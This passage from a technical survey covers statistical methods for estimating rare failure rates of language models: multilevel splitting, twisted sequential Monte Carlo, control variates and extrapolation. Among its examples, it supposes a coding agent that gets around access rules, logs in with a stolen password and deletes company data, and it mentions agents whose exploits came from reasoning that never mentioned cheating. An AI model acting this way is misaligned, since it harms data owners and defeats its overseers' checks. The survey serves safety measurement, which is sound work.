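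The bins do affect the variance. Some of it comes from generation, because each new stretch of text unpredictably makes failure more or less likely. The rest comes from copying, because the responses in a bin have different chances of failing and the draw may pick an unrepresentative set. A bin's contribution to each part is the square of its total weight, times the corresponding variance within the bin, divided by the number of responses it holds. Good bins therefore group responses that are about equally likely to fail. The progress score only has to separate responses with different chances of failing, not estimate those chances correctly.

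Liu and colleagues tried using the judge's score for the unfinished text, but early in a response there may be nothing harmful to score. Their hybrid version therefore first clusters the partial responses by the model's internal activations, then switches to the judge's score later. Neither stage requires training a new model.

They tested this on the toxic-story task from the importance-sampling section, which used TinyStories-33M and had a failure rate of 1.24 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. The table shows results for runs of 14,336 samples. The figures for plain sampling are calculated from that failure rate, and the efficiency of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, described below, from its reported spread.

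| Method | Standard deviation ÷ true rate | Runs that returned zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2.4 | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then judge's score | 1.6 | 3% | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's score throughout | 3.9 | 6% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 5.6 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 3.5 | 13% | 0.47 |

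The best version needs about half as many samples as plain sampling, a much smaller saving than in the idealised calculation. At this failure rate, estimating with a 20% relative error would take about 2 million samples with plain sampling, about 930,000 with this method, and a few thousand with six-level splitting under ideal conditions. The version in the table also uses one of the best of several choices of activations, and another choice did no better than plain sampling.

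Liu and colleagues also report that the average over 40 runs came within 1% to 4% of the reference rate for the three hybrid versions in their main comparison. Agreement this close is partly luck, because the reference rate itself has a relative error of 28%. It comes from about a million plain samples, only 13 of which were toxic stories.

The gain is less clear on Llama-3.1-8B. In the StrongREJECT tests from the importance-sampling section, the hybrid method's average estimates had errors of 14% for disinformation, 16% for hate and harassment and 26% for illegal goods, all smaller than those of importance sampling. But its five runs per category varied by 0.52, 0.76 and 0.07 percentage points. Plain sampling with the same 1,024 rollouts should vary by about 0.50, 0.60 and 0.16 points, so the hybrid method was clearly steadier only for illegal goods, the rarest category. In the disinformation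 test, splitting hardly moved the samples towards harm, as 2.9% of the final responses were harmful, compared with 2.6% with plain sampling.

More distinctively, the samples remain usable if someone changes the definition of failure. With another story prompt, Liu and colleagues first counted stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then lowered the threshold to 3, which raised the true rate from 4.4 × 10<sup>-5</sup> to 2.9 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. The hybrid estimates from the old samples were within about 2% of the new rate. Importance sampling and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which had targeted the original failures, gave estimates about 60% too low.

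### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

*Sequential Monte Carlo* also extends many partial responses in parallel and copies the promising ones, but it usually copies them in proportion to a score instead of filling bins. In the twisted version, the score is based on an estimate of how promising each partial response is, given the behaviour wanted by the end of the response. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applies this to language models by learning *twist functions* that provide these estimates.

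Let *h<sub>k</sub>* be the twist at checkpoint *k*. Between checkpoints, a response's weight is multiplied by *h<sub>k</sub>*/*h<sub>k−1</sub>*, and responses with a higher ratio get more copies. Along any path the intermediate twists cancel:

(*h*<sub>1</sub>/*h*<sub>0</sub>) × (*h*<sub>2</sub>/*h*<sub>1</sub>) × … × (*h<sub>L</sub>*/*h<sub>L−1</sub>*) = *h<sub>L</sub>*/*h*<sub>0</sub>.

With *h*<sub>0</sub> set to 1 and *h<sub>L</sub>* set to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, only real failures count towards the estimate. The estimated rate is the product of the average ratios at the checkpoints. If the method also changes how the model generates text, each ratio needs an importance weight to correct for that. *Foresight* (2026) states that, for the estimate to be unbiased, the intermediate twists must be positive, finite and fixed independently of the samples in the run. A tester who adjusts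 the twists using those samples therefore loses the guarantee of an unbiased estimate.

Bad twists still make the estimate noisy. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tested a version with no learned twists, which instead sampled 20 two-token continuations of each partial response. Across ten events with rates between 10<sup>-9</sup> and 10<sup>-6</sup>, it averaged 0.87 times the efficiency of plain sampling. Twists are also hard to learn. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* attributes this difficulty to sparse training signals when the base model rarely produces the wanted outputs, and addresses it by repeatedly retraining that model on its own guided outputs.

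Intermediate levels are another way around this problem, because a method can learn from moderately rare outputs before moving to rarer ones. In August 2026, Liu and three co-authors published an adaptive multilevel version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events in language models. Liu and colleagues class it with the methods that have to learn a proposal, which their weighted ensemble doesn't need. Their main October comparisons used the 2024 method as the baseline, so the results don't show whether adding levels would have closed the gap with the weighted ensemble.

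### Splitting prompts

When the prompts are random, each sample is a whole prompt, scored on the model's response. There is no unfinished text to continue, so the tester has to make the copies differ in another way. *Subset simulation*, which engineers have used for over two decades to estimate the chance of structural failure, makes small changes to each surviving prompt and rejects any change that lowers its score below the current level.

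Eshra and colleagues use multilevel splitting in their method, RARETRAP. They represent each prompt by 200 random numbers. A fixed formula converts these into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate. They send 1,000 prompts to the target model and keep the 100 with the most extreme responses. They then start a random walk from each of the 100, changing its 200 numbers slightly, to add 900 new prompts at the next level. The method needs only the target's replies, so it works on commercial models.

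One test asked how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, on high reasoning effort, would generate at least 20,000 tokens. The top tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 878 tokens, and the next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118. At the last level, 335 of 1,000 responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10<sup>-4</sup>,

from 3,700 responses. If the samples at each level were independent, the relative error would be 17%, and plain sampling would need about 100,000 responses to match it. The real saving is smaller, because neighbouring steps of a random walk resemble each other.

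At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens 1.3% of the time. Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open models for excessive length and for repetitive text, with two surrogates each. In 16 of these 40 tests, the rate was so high that 200 plain samples were enough. The lowest rate was 4.1 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, for repetition by Qwen3-14B.

In each of four set-ups, the average estimate from five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. The paper claims no accuracy for much lower rates. Tied scores are one known source of error. If many responses have the same length, 150 of 1,000 prompts may reach a threshold meant to select 100. The method still multiplies by 0.1 instead of 0.15, so the estimate is a third too low.

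The rates also depend heavily on the surrogate. Nemotron Nano 9B generated at least 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but for 0.9% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. The prompts are mostly odd strings of tokens, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the first set sent to Claude. By the fourth level, the filter blocked only about 30%, since a blocked prompt cannot produce a long answer. Eshra and colleagues do not present their estimates as rates in real use.

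Length is an unusually convenient progress score because it rises in small steps towards the failure. Most harmful behaviours have no such score. In *SCARCE*, Wang and colleagues derive one from labelled examples by measuring how close the model's internal representation of an input is to those of known failures. They first tested the method on misread handwritten digits, where plain sampling could measure the true failure rates. The method's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of ordinary subset simulation with a tuned score, which consistently overestimated the rates.

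They then estimated how often jailbreaks would succeed in a population of users of whom a small fraction are attackers. The representations came from Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies unsafe text. Since closeness to known jailbreaks is not the same as a successful jailbreak, the method estimates the probability of the high-scoring region *A* and then corrects it:

P(jailbreak) = P(*A*) × precision/recall.

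Precision is the share of *A* that is real jailbreaks, and recall is the share of real jailbreaks that fall in *A*. When there was at least one attacker per 1,000 users, the average error was 2.6%. However, the reference rates had intervals of about ±28%, so the test cannot confirm that accuracy.

The correction also has to be measured on the population under test. Suppose *A* contains 90% of jailbreaks and one in every 10,000 harmless inputs. At a jailbreak rate of 10<sup>-3</sup>, the correction factor is almost 1. At a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>, most inputs in *A* would be harmless, and using the same factor would make the estimate about 11 times too high. To measure precision at the lower rate, the tester needs labelled inputs from the high-scoring region. To measure recall, the tester needs a representative set of real jailbreaks, which isn't available.

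Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds even if the tester stops early. If the estimated chance of passing each level is not too high on average, the running estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20 times the probability it is estimating. As with importance sampling, this gives a lower bound on the true rate but does not protect against an estimate that is too low.

### Splitting internal activations

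A random walk through text is awkward because changing one token can change the model's behaviour completely. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead applied splitting to the model's internal activations, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts. They used Wu and Hilton's test, in which the rare event is a small model choosing a particular unlikely token on a random prompt. Their progress score is that token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The model outputs the token when the score rises above zero.

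The method, GA-AMLS, starts from 2,000 activations from the last layer, just before the model computes its output. At each level it keeps the top 40%, copies them, and moves each copy through 900 small random steps. The steps must favour activations that real prompts tend to produce, which requires a formula for how common each activation is. Parulekar and Liu fit one to 65,536 activations from random prompts. The formula treats the coordinates as independent after a rescaling and gives each one a Student-t distribution, which makes extreme values more likely than a normal distribution does.

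At a rate of 10<sup>-9</sup>, this takes about 23 levels and 40 million evaluations of the final layer, each of which takes far less compute than a full run of the model. Plain sampling would need 25 billion full runs. But the result is the token's probability under the fitted formula. If the formula is wrong about how often extreme activations occur, the estimate is biased, and more samples or steps will not correct it. Some of the activations may also be impossible to produce with any prompt.

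The tests used Wu and Hilton's models, prompt distributions and range of rates (10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup>). GA-AMLS was clearly better than the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about equal on the two-layer model, under a loss function that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally. Importance sampling over prompts often found no examples of the rarest tokens and returned zero. When the loss function penalised underestimates more, an older activation-based method did better than GA-AMLS because it tends to overestimate.

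Some GA-AMLS estimates were far too low on strings of hexadecimal characters, which Parulekar and Liu traced to the fitted formula. They also repeated the estimates five times for each of 264 targets. The five runs typically agreed to within about 25%, but the errors varied from token to token by a factor of between 5 and more than 1,000, so repeating the method would not alert a tester to these errors.

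### Gradual tilting instead of hard levels

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, by Dorman and colleagues, replaces the hard cut-offs with a series of tilted distributions, none of which rules out any response. Each one multiplies a response's ordinary probability by e<sup>*b* × score</sup>. At *b* = 0 the tilted distribution is the model's own, and as *b* rises, high-scoring responses become more common.

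To sample from a tilted distribution, the method cuts a finished response at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It keeps the new version if the score is higher. If the score falls by *d*, it keeps the new version with probability e<sup>−*bd*</sup> and otherwise returns to the old one. For responses of fixed length, the model's token probabilities cancel out of this rule, so the tester needs only the text. The method raises *b* in ten steps, starting each from the responses from the previous step. It then reweights all the responses to recover their probabilities under the original model.

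Dorman and colleagues tested TinyStories-8M on one main prompt, about a rhinoceros, with responses of 100 tokens. They measured how often its stories were hard to read, which is unusual for a model trained on children's stories, and how often it wrote text to which it assigned a very high or very low probability. With about 400 million tokens for each method, tilting could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. Some of the hardest stories to read repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the model assigned quite a high probability to this repetition once it had started.

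Doubling the number of steps changed some estimates for the rarest scores by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues trust these estimates only to the right order of magnitude. The method also depends on a score that rises gradually. Most safety failures are simply present or absent, and for such behaviours Dorman and colleagues advise building a smooth substitute score. The lack of a gradually rising score may also explain the result in the importance-sampling section, where the method found none of the rarest word sequences.

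### Splitting an agent's rollout

None of these studies applied splitting to tool-using agents, although agents could benefit most. At a dollar per rollout, reducing 25 million rollouts to even 69,000 would save about $24.9 million.

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a coding agent deletes a company's data without permission. The levels could be meeting an obstacle, looking for a way around the access rules, finding someone else's password and logging in with it. To split a rollout at one of these points, the tester has to copy everything that could affect what happens next, including the agent's full context and the files, running programs, databases and login sessions it has been using. Each copy then needs its own environment, or one agent's deletion would change what the others see.

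Virtual machines make much of this possible for a self-contained test, because software can save their state and restore it many times. The tester can't copy a live website or a person answering the agent's emails, so would have to simulate them. If the state can't be saved, the tester can replay the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment, but this works only if the environment responds the same way each time. Replaying is also slower than copying.

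The choice of levels also matters. An agent that already has permission to delete files doesn't need to find a password, so discarding every rollout in which the agent hasn't found one would miss its failures. A weighted ensemble would keep some of those rollouts.

### When splitting fails

Splitting cannot help with failures that have no warning signs. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of issuing a delete command at one particular step, whatever it did before. All its partial rollouts are equally likely to fail, so there is no reason to copy one instead of another. Copying them anyway leaves the final rollouts with unequal weights and makes the estimate noisier than plain sampling, as happened with Liu and colleagues' random bins. A tester who can see the token probabilities would do better to record the probability of the delete command at that step.

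The progress score may also miss the early signs of a failure. Most of the early exploits in EleutherAI's experiment came from reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so a score based on mentions of cheating would have ranked them with honest solutions. In the email example, a weighted ensemble that scores the opening words for compliance would put emails that begin with a warning in the same bin as refusals. With 500 of its 1,000 responses in that bin, it would find no such email in 99.5% of runs. Even if it measured the emails without a warning perfectly, its estimate in those runs would be 10<sup>-6</sup>, ten times too low. In the remaining runs, its estimate would be at least 2 × 10<sup>-3</sup>, about 200 times too high.

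Repeated copying can also leave only the descendants of one early sample. If a tenth of the samples survive each level, and copies of the same sample stay so similar that they survive or are dropped together, 1,350 original samples shrink to 135 families after one level, about 14 after two and one after three. The final set may still contain hundreds of failures, but they could all share an opening and belong to the same failure mode, in which case the judge's count would greatly overstate the tester's evidence.

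Recording each sample's ancestor makes this easy to detect. If the final failures have few distinct ancestors, or the effective sample size is low at any checkpoint, the estimate depends on a few chance events early in the run. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* applied sequential Monte Carlo to mathematics problems and found that a low effective sample size strongly predicted failures. The remedies are to copy less often, use more samples, or compare several independent runs. Comparing runs shows whether the estimate depends on chance ancestors, but the runs will agree with each other if the progress score overlooks the same failure mode every time.

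## Using cheap correlated measurements: control variates

A *control variate* is a second quantity that the tester measures on each rollout. It tends to be high when the rollout is a failure, and the tester already knows its average over all rollouts. If its average in the sample is higher than that by chance, the failure count is probably too high as well, and the tester can adjust it downwards. Unlike importance sampling and splitting, this method doesn't change which rollouts the tester sees.

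The first measurement is a trusted label from a person or a slower, more accurate model. The second is usually the verdict of a fast, cheap judge.

### The estimator and its best coefficient

Let *Y* be 1 if the trusted label marks a rollout as a failure and 0 otherwise, so that the behaviour rate *p* is the mean of *Y*. Let *F* be the cheap judge's verdict, also 1 or 0, and suppose for now that its mean *μ* is known. The tester collects both measurements on *n* rollouts and calculates

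estimated rate = *Ȳ* − *b*(*F̄* − *μ*),

where the bars denote sample averages and *b* is a coefficient. If the tester fixes *b* in advance, the correction averages zero, because *F̄* has mean *μ*. The estimate is therefore unbiased, however bad the cheap judge is. Its variance is

(Var(*Y*) − 2*b* Cov(*Y*, *F*) + *b*<sup>2</sup> Var(*F*))/*n*.

This is a quadratic in *b*, with its minimum at *b*\* = Cov(*Y*, *F*)/Var(*F*). Substituting *b*\* gives

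Var(*Y*)(1 − *ρ*<sup>2</sup>)/*n*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between *Y* and *F*. The number of labels needed for a given precision falls by the same fraction, *ρ*<sup>2</sup>. A correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of the labels.

Since 2023 this estimator has been widely known as *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI. The original version sets *b* = 1, and the later PPI++ estimates the best *b* from the labelled data. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) explains how to use it to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. If several rollouts share a prompt, the tester has to measure the correlation across prompts instead of across individual rollouts. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains this for grouped data in general.

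### Why rare failures make a high correlation hard

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, express the correlation in terms of the rate *p*, the share *s* of failures that the judge flags and the share *a* of harmless rollouts that it flags. When *p* is small, their formulas reduce to

*ρ*<sup>2</sup> ≈ *s* × *sp*/(*sp* + *a*).

The first factor is the judge's recall and the second is its precision, the share of its flags that are real failures. The table assumes a failure rate of 10<sup>-4</sup> and a judge that catches 90% of failures.

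| False-positive rate | Precision | Correlation | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-2</sup> | 0.9% | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| 10<sup>-3</sup> | 8% | 0.27 | 7% |
| 10<sup>-4</sup> | 47% | 0.65 | 43% |
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 90% | 0.90 | 81% |
| 0 | 100% | 0.95 | 90% |

A judge that wrongly flags one harmless rollout in 1,000 would save 88% of the labels if the failure rate were 10%. At a failure rate of 10<sup>-4</sup>, it would save only 7%, because false alarms would outnumber failures about ten to one. To save half the labels at that rate, its false alarms would have to be slightly rarer than failures, at about one in 14,000 harmless rollouts.

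The coefficient also matters more when failures are rare. For small *p*, the best coefficient is roughly the judge's precision, which is 0.08 for the judge with a false-positive rate of 10<sup>-3</sup>. Original PPI uses a coefficient of 1, so the false alarms would make the variance ten times as high as it would be without the judge.

### Fitting the coefficient on the same labels

A tester who doesn't know the best coefficient can estimate it from the labelled rollouts, but the estimate of the rate is then no longer exactly unbiased. When the sample contains unusually many flagged failures, the fitted coefficient tends to be too large, so the downward correction is too big. When the sample contains unusually few, the coefficient tends to be too small, so the upward correction is too small. Both errors lower the estimate, so it is too low on average.

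*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact bias for a version that takes the mean and variance of *F* from a very large unlabelled pool. With a yes-or-no judge and rare flags, the bias is very nearly −*b*\*/*n*, which is negligible for common outcomes but not always for rare ones. For the judge with a false-positive rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>, *b*\* is 0.9. Reaching a 20% relative error takes 250,000 labels without a judge, and an 81% reduction would bring that to 47,500. With 47,500 labels, the bias is −1.9 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, or 19% of the true rate, which makes the model look safer than it is.

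The tester can remove the bias by splitting the labels in half, fitting a coefficient on each half, applying it to the other half, and averaging the two estimates. This works because each coefficient is independent of the rollouts it corrects. But each half contains only a few failures, so the coefficients are noisy. By Mani and colleagues' variance formula, the split version would need about 119,000 labels in this example, a reduction of 52% instead of 81%.

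Fitting can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Without splitting, the usual formula always gives a smaller variance than the labels alone would, even when the true error is larger. In Mani and colleagues' tests on protein data with 20 labels, the resulting intervals contained the true mean only 87% of the time.

A tester with a precise judge can avoid the problem by fixing the coefficient at 1. In the example, this requires 80% fewer labels and adds no bias. With a less precise judge, the tester could use a coefficient estimated from an earlier, separate set of labels.

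### Labels saved, not rollouts

In practice the tester doesn't know the cheap judge's mean either, and has to estimate it by running the judge on many rollouts. Suppose the tester generates *M* rollouts, runs the cheap judge on all of them and gets trusted labels for a random *n*. With the best coefficient, the variance is

Var(*Y*)/*M* + (1/*n* − 1/*M*) × Var(*Y*)(1 − *ρ*<sup>2</sup>).

The first term is the variance of plain sampling with trusted labels on all *M* rollouts, and no cheap judge can reduce it. At a rate of 10<sup>-4</sup>, reaching a 20% relative error takes at least 250,000 rollouts, even with a perfect cheap judge.

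Getting close to the full saving takes more rollouts than plain sampling does. If the tester generates 500,000 rollouts, the judge with a false-positive rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> reduces the number of labels from 250,000 to about 80,000. This is worthwhile if people are labelling short answers, but not if the model is an agent that costs a dollar per rollout and two cents to judge.

### What tests on language models have saved

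*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) uses automatic metrics as control variates for human ratings of summaries and answers to questions. This reduced costs by only 7% to 13%, and the paper proves that no unbiased estimator could do better with the same metrics and human ratings.

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimates how often people prefer one model's answer to another's. It uses about 33,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and about 3,400 from the MT Bench benchmark. The cheap judges are GPT-4 and three smaller reward models, which score answers.

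| Cheap judge | Labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Labels saved, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

The fine-tuning used human preferences about other models, so a developer could train a judge on old labels and use it on a new model. Across repeated small samples of the labels, the actual savings closely matched *ρ*<sup>2</sup>. Fitting the coefficient on the same labels introduced negligible bias, as one would expect for win rates, which are far from zero.

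Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, estimated how the accuracy of three models varied with features such as question difficulty. They used eight benchmarks of 500 questions, with labels for 50, 100 or 200 of them. They combined the labels with six measurements of each answer: an average judge score, comparisons with the answers of three other models, the model's stated confidence and the disagreement between judge prompts. This reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 5.5 on average, compared with using the labels alone. When the judge score was the only measurement added, the factor was 1.05, and with 50 labels it made the estimates worse.

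However, they measured error against the models' results on the same 500 questions, so labelling every question would remove all error. A behaviour rate concerns rollouts that nobody has drawn yet. For that kind of target, their formula limits the gain to at most the total number of questions divided by the number labelled, which is 2.5 with 200 labels.

Both studies estimated win rates or accuracies, for which a judge with a false-positive rate of a few per cent can still be useful, but neither tested rare events.

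### Checking flagged and unflagged rollouts at different rates

Chen and colleagues prove that with a yes-or-no judge, the factor 1 − *ρ*<sup>2</sup> is the best that any approximately unbiased estimator can achieve in large samples. But this limit assumes that the tester chooses at random which rollouts to label. A tester can do much better by labelling all the flagged rollouts and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If the judge flags a share *f* of all rollouts, the estimate is

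*f* × (share of failures among the checked flags) + (1 − *f*) × (share of failures among the checked unflagged rollouts).

The table compares the two designs for 500,000 rollouts, a rate of 10<sup>-4</sup>, a 20% relative error, and a judge that catches 90% of failures.

| Judge's false-positive rate | Labels chosen at random, with control variate | All flags plus a random sample of the rest |
|---|---|---|
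| 10<sup>-3</sup> | 240,000 | 46,000 |
| 10<sup>-4</sup> | 182,000 | 45,600 |
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 80,000 | 45,500 |

False alarms hardly matter in the second design, because even the worst of these judges produces only about 545 flags. Applying Neyman allocation to labels instead of prompts also leads to this design, since for that judge it means checking flagged rollouts at 87 times the rate of unflagged ones, or in practice checking every flagged rollout.

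The tester uses nearly all the labels to look for failures that the judge missed. A tester who labels too few unflagged rollouts may not notice that the judge is bad. If the judge catches only half the failures and the tester checks 10,000 unflagged rollouts, there is a 61% chance that none of them is a failure. In that case, the estimate is about half the true rate.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports this difficulty with records of agents' work. For each benchmark, the researchers aimed to have people review 25 records that an automatic scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not. They struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many violations the scanner caught had wide intervals.

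A graded score can help by directing more labels to unflagged rollouts that look suspicious. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has used daily for over a year to measure what share of the content people see breaks its rules. The chance of choosing an item for labelling is proportional to its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant. A language model labels the chosen items, and the estimate weights each one to correct for its chance of being chosen. The risk score is never used as a label, so a bad score widens the intervals but does not bias the estimate.

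This is importance sampling applied to labels, so a violation with a very low risk score can get a very large weight. The small constant limits that weight. Dobi and colleagues also found in simulations that following the risk score too closely made the results much worse.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined this kind of weighting with dividing the examples into groups and giving each group labels in proportion to its size. They tested the method on six classifiers with error rates between 0.44% and 18.9%. On handwritten digits, where the error rate was 1%, its mean squared error with 100 labels was one ninth that of random sampling. For a breast-cancer classifier with 50 labels, weighting alone was slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were poor guides, but adding groups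 made it 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared the gains from choosing well which items to label with the gains from correcting the estimate afterwards. They used three sets of human preferences and ratings of 19 question-answering systems, and labelled about a quarter of the items. After they sorted the items into ten groups by score and labelled the same share of each, the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

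Labelling some groups more heavily than others had larger effects in both directions, ranging from a 49.5% reduction in squared error to a 71.7% increase across the 19 systems. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top group were almost 1, which implied that people would nearly always agree, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5. But people rated only 77% of those answers as supported by their evidence. These outcomes were common, but the same mistake would be serious for rare failures if a judge confidently scored harmful rollouts as harmless.

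### Measurements that could save rollouts

A control variate saves rollouts only if the tester can find its mean without generating more full rollouts. One candidate is a predictor that takes only the prompt as input, because the tester can average its predictions over millions of prompts without generating any responses. Even a perfect predictor of this kind would give only each prompt's failure rate, not which rollouts fail. For rare behaviours, its squared correlation with the outcome is at most about the average failure rate of the prompts that the failures come from. In the earlier case, where one prompt in 10,000 produces a harmful answer a tenth of the time, a perfect predictor would save 10% of the rollouts. It would save nothing if every prompt had the same failure rate.

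The same predictor is much more useful for choosing prompts. If it could identify the dangerous ones, 225 rollouts on them would measure their failure rate to within 20%, and multiplying that rate by their share of all prompts would give the average rate across all prompts. Plain sampling would take 2.5 million rollouts. The tester would still have to sample the other prompts to check whether the predictor had missed any dangerous ones. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies the related problem of deciding which prompts to sample further, using the results of a few rollouts per prompt and similarities between prompts, but its aim is to find failures rather than to estimate a rate.

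A predictor can also use the first few tokens of a response. Suppose again that a model begins to comply in 1% of responses and that 5% of those become harmful. A predictor that detected compliant openings, used as a control variate, would reduce the number of full rollouts needed by 5%. But if refusals never turn harmful, a tester could generate 50,000 openings, finish only the 500 or so compliant ones, and get the same precision as by finishing all of them. If some refusals do turn harmful, also finishing a random sample of them would keep the estimate unbiased.

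A developer who has measured an earlier checkpoint's rate precisely can run both checkpoints on the same prompts and use the earlier one's outcome as the control variate, with its measured rate as the known mean. When estimating the rate on a single prompt, this doesn't reduce the variance, because the two checkpoints sample their tokens independently. In the example with one dangerous prompt in 10,000, the correlation between the two outcomes is about 0.1 if the rates haven't changed, so the variance falls by about 1%, but the tester has to generate twice as many rollouts.

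Comparing the checkpoints on the same rollouts works better. Each stored rollout from the old checkpoint has an importance weight *w*, its probability under the new checkpoint divided by its probability under the old one. The estimated change in the rate is the average of *w* − 1 over the old rollouts, counting harmless ones as zero. If the weights of the failures typically differ from 1 by 10%, the variance of this estimate is about 1% of the variance of a new measurement with the same number of rollouts. The tester only has to score the stored failures under the new checkpoint, without generating new rollouts. But the weights vary more as responses get longer and training continues, and the estimate will miss any kind of failure that the old checkpoint hardly ever produced.

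If the aim is only to save labels when comparing two checkpoints, the difference between the cheap judge's scores for them has to correlate with the difference between their outcomes. Chen and colleagues show that this correlation can be low even when the judge does well on each checkpoint separately. Zhang and colleagues give an estimator for such differences but did not test it on real data.

### Reward baselines in policy-gradient training

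The baseline that trainers subtract from rewards is also a control variate, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter with analysing its effect on the noise in 2004. Let *R* be a rollout's reward and *S* the gradient of the log of its probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout more probable. With a baseline *B*, the rollout's contribution to the update is

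(*R* − *B*)*S*.

The probabilities of all possible rollouts always add up to 1, so *S* averages exactly zero. If *B* depends only on the prompt, *BS* also averages zero, and subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged, as *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) proves. Because we know this mean exactly, we need no extra rollouts to estimate it. The best *B* is the average reward with each rollout weighted by the squared length of its *S*, as *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) also derives.

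Suppose each failure has a reward of −1, every other rollout has a reward of 0, and the length of *S* is unrelated to failure. The best baseline is then the average reward, −*p*. It reduces the mean squared size of a contribution from *p* to *p*(1 − *p*), in units of the average squared length of *S*. This removes a fraction *p* of the noise, which is half when half of rollouts fail but only one part in 10,000 when the failure rate is 10<sup>-4</sup>.

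If the reward is 1 for each harmless rollout and 0 for each failure, the baseline reduces the mean squared size from nearly 1 to about *p*. This reduction is much larger than with the penalty only because rewarding every ordinary rollout adds noise, which the baseline removes, so the result is the same in both cases. The remaining noise comes from the small, random number of failures in the batch, and its size relative to the update is still proportional to 1/√(*np*).

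*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different control variate. Its method averages *S* over only the successful rollouts, which is noisy when few succeed, so it subtracts the average of *S* over the whole batch. If *K* of *N* rollouts succeed, and the rollouts' gradients are independent and similar in length, this removes a fraction *K*/*N* of the noise. The same calculation applies to rare failures, so with one failure in a batch of 128, the reduction would be 0.8%.

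## Extrapolating from rates high enough to measure

To extrapolate, the tester measures failure rates where failures are common, fits a trend, and extends it to rates too low to measure. This takes fewer rollouts than importance sampling or splitting, but it lacks their guarantee that a sound estimate approaches the true rate with enough samples.

Suppose a tester can blend the target model with a less safe version of it. On the deceptive-email request, the blend fails 10% of the time when the target's share is 0.2, and 1% of the time when it is 0.4. If each further increase of 0.2 divides the rate by ten, the target itself fails at a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>. Estimating this rate from the two blends with a 20% relative error takes about 60,000 rollouts, compared with 2.5 million for plain sampling. But if the logarithm of the rate falls 20% more slowly over the unmeasured stretch, the true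 rate is 4 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, four times the estimate. More rollouts at the two measured points would not reveal the error.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues used extrapolation to get from a small number of prompts to a large one. A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know how high the highest failure rate will be among 100,000 prompts of the same kind. They give a prompt with failure rate *p* the score

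*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above *ψ* lies on a straight line, *aψ* + *b*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Setting the share equal to 1/*n* gives the score that one prompt in *n* should exceed:

*ψ*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the tenth-highest rate among 1,000 prompts is 10<sup>-8</sup> and the highest is 10<sup>-4</sup>. The exponent halves from one to the other, so the highest rate is forecast to be 10<sup>-2</sup> among 10,000 prompts and 10<sup>-1</sup> among 100,000.

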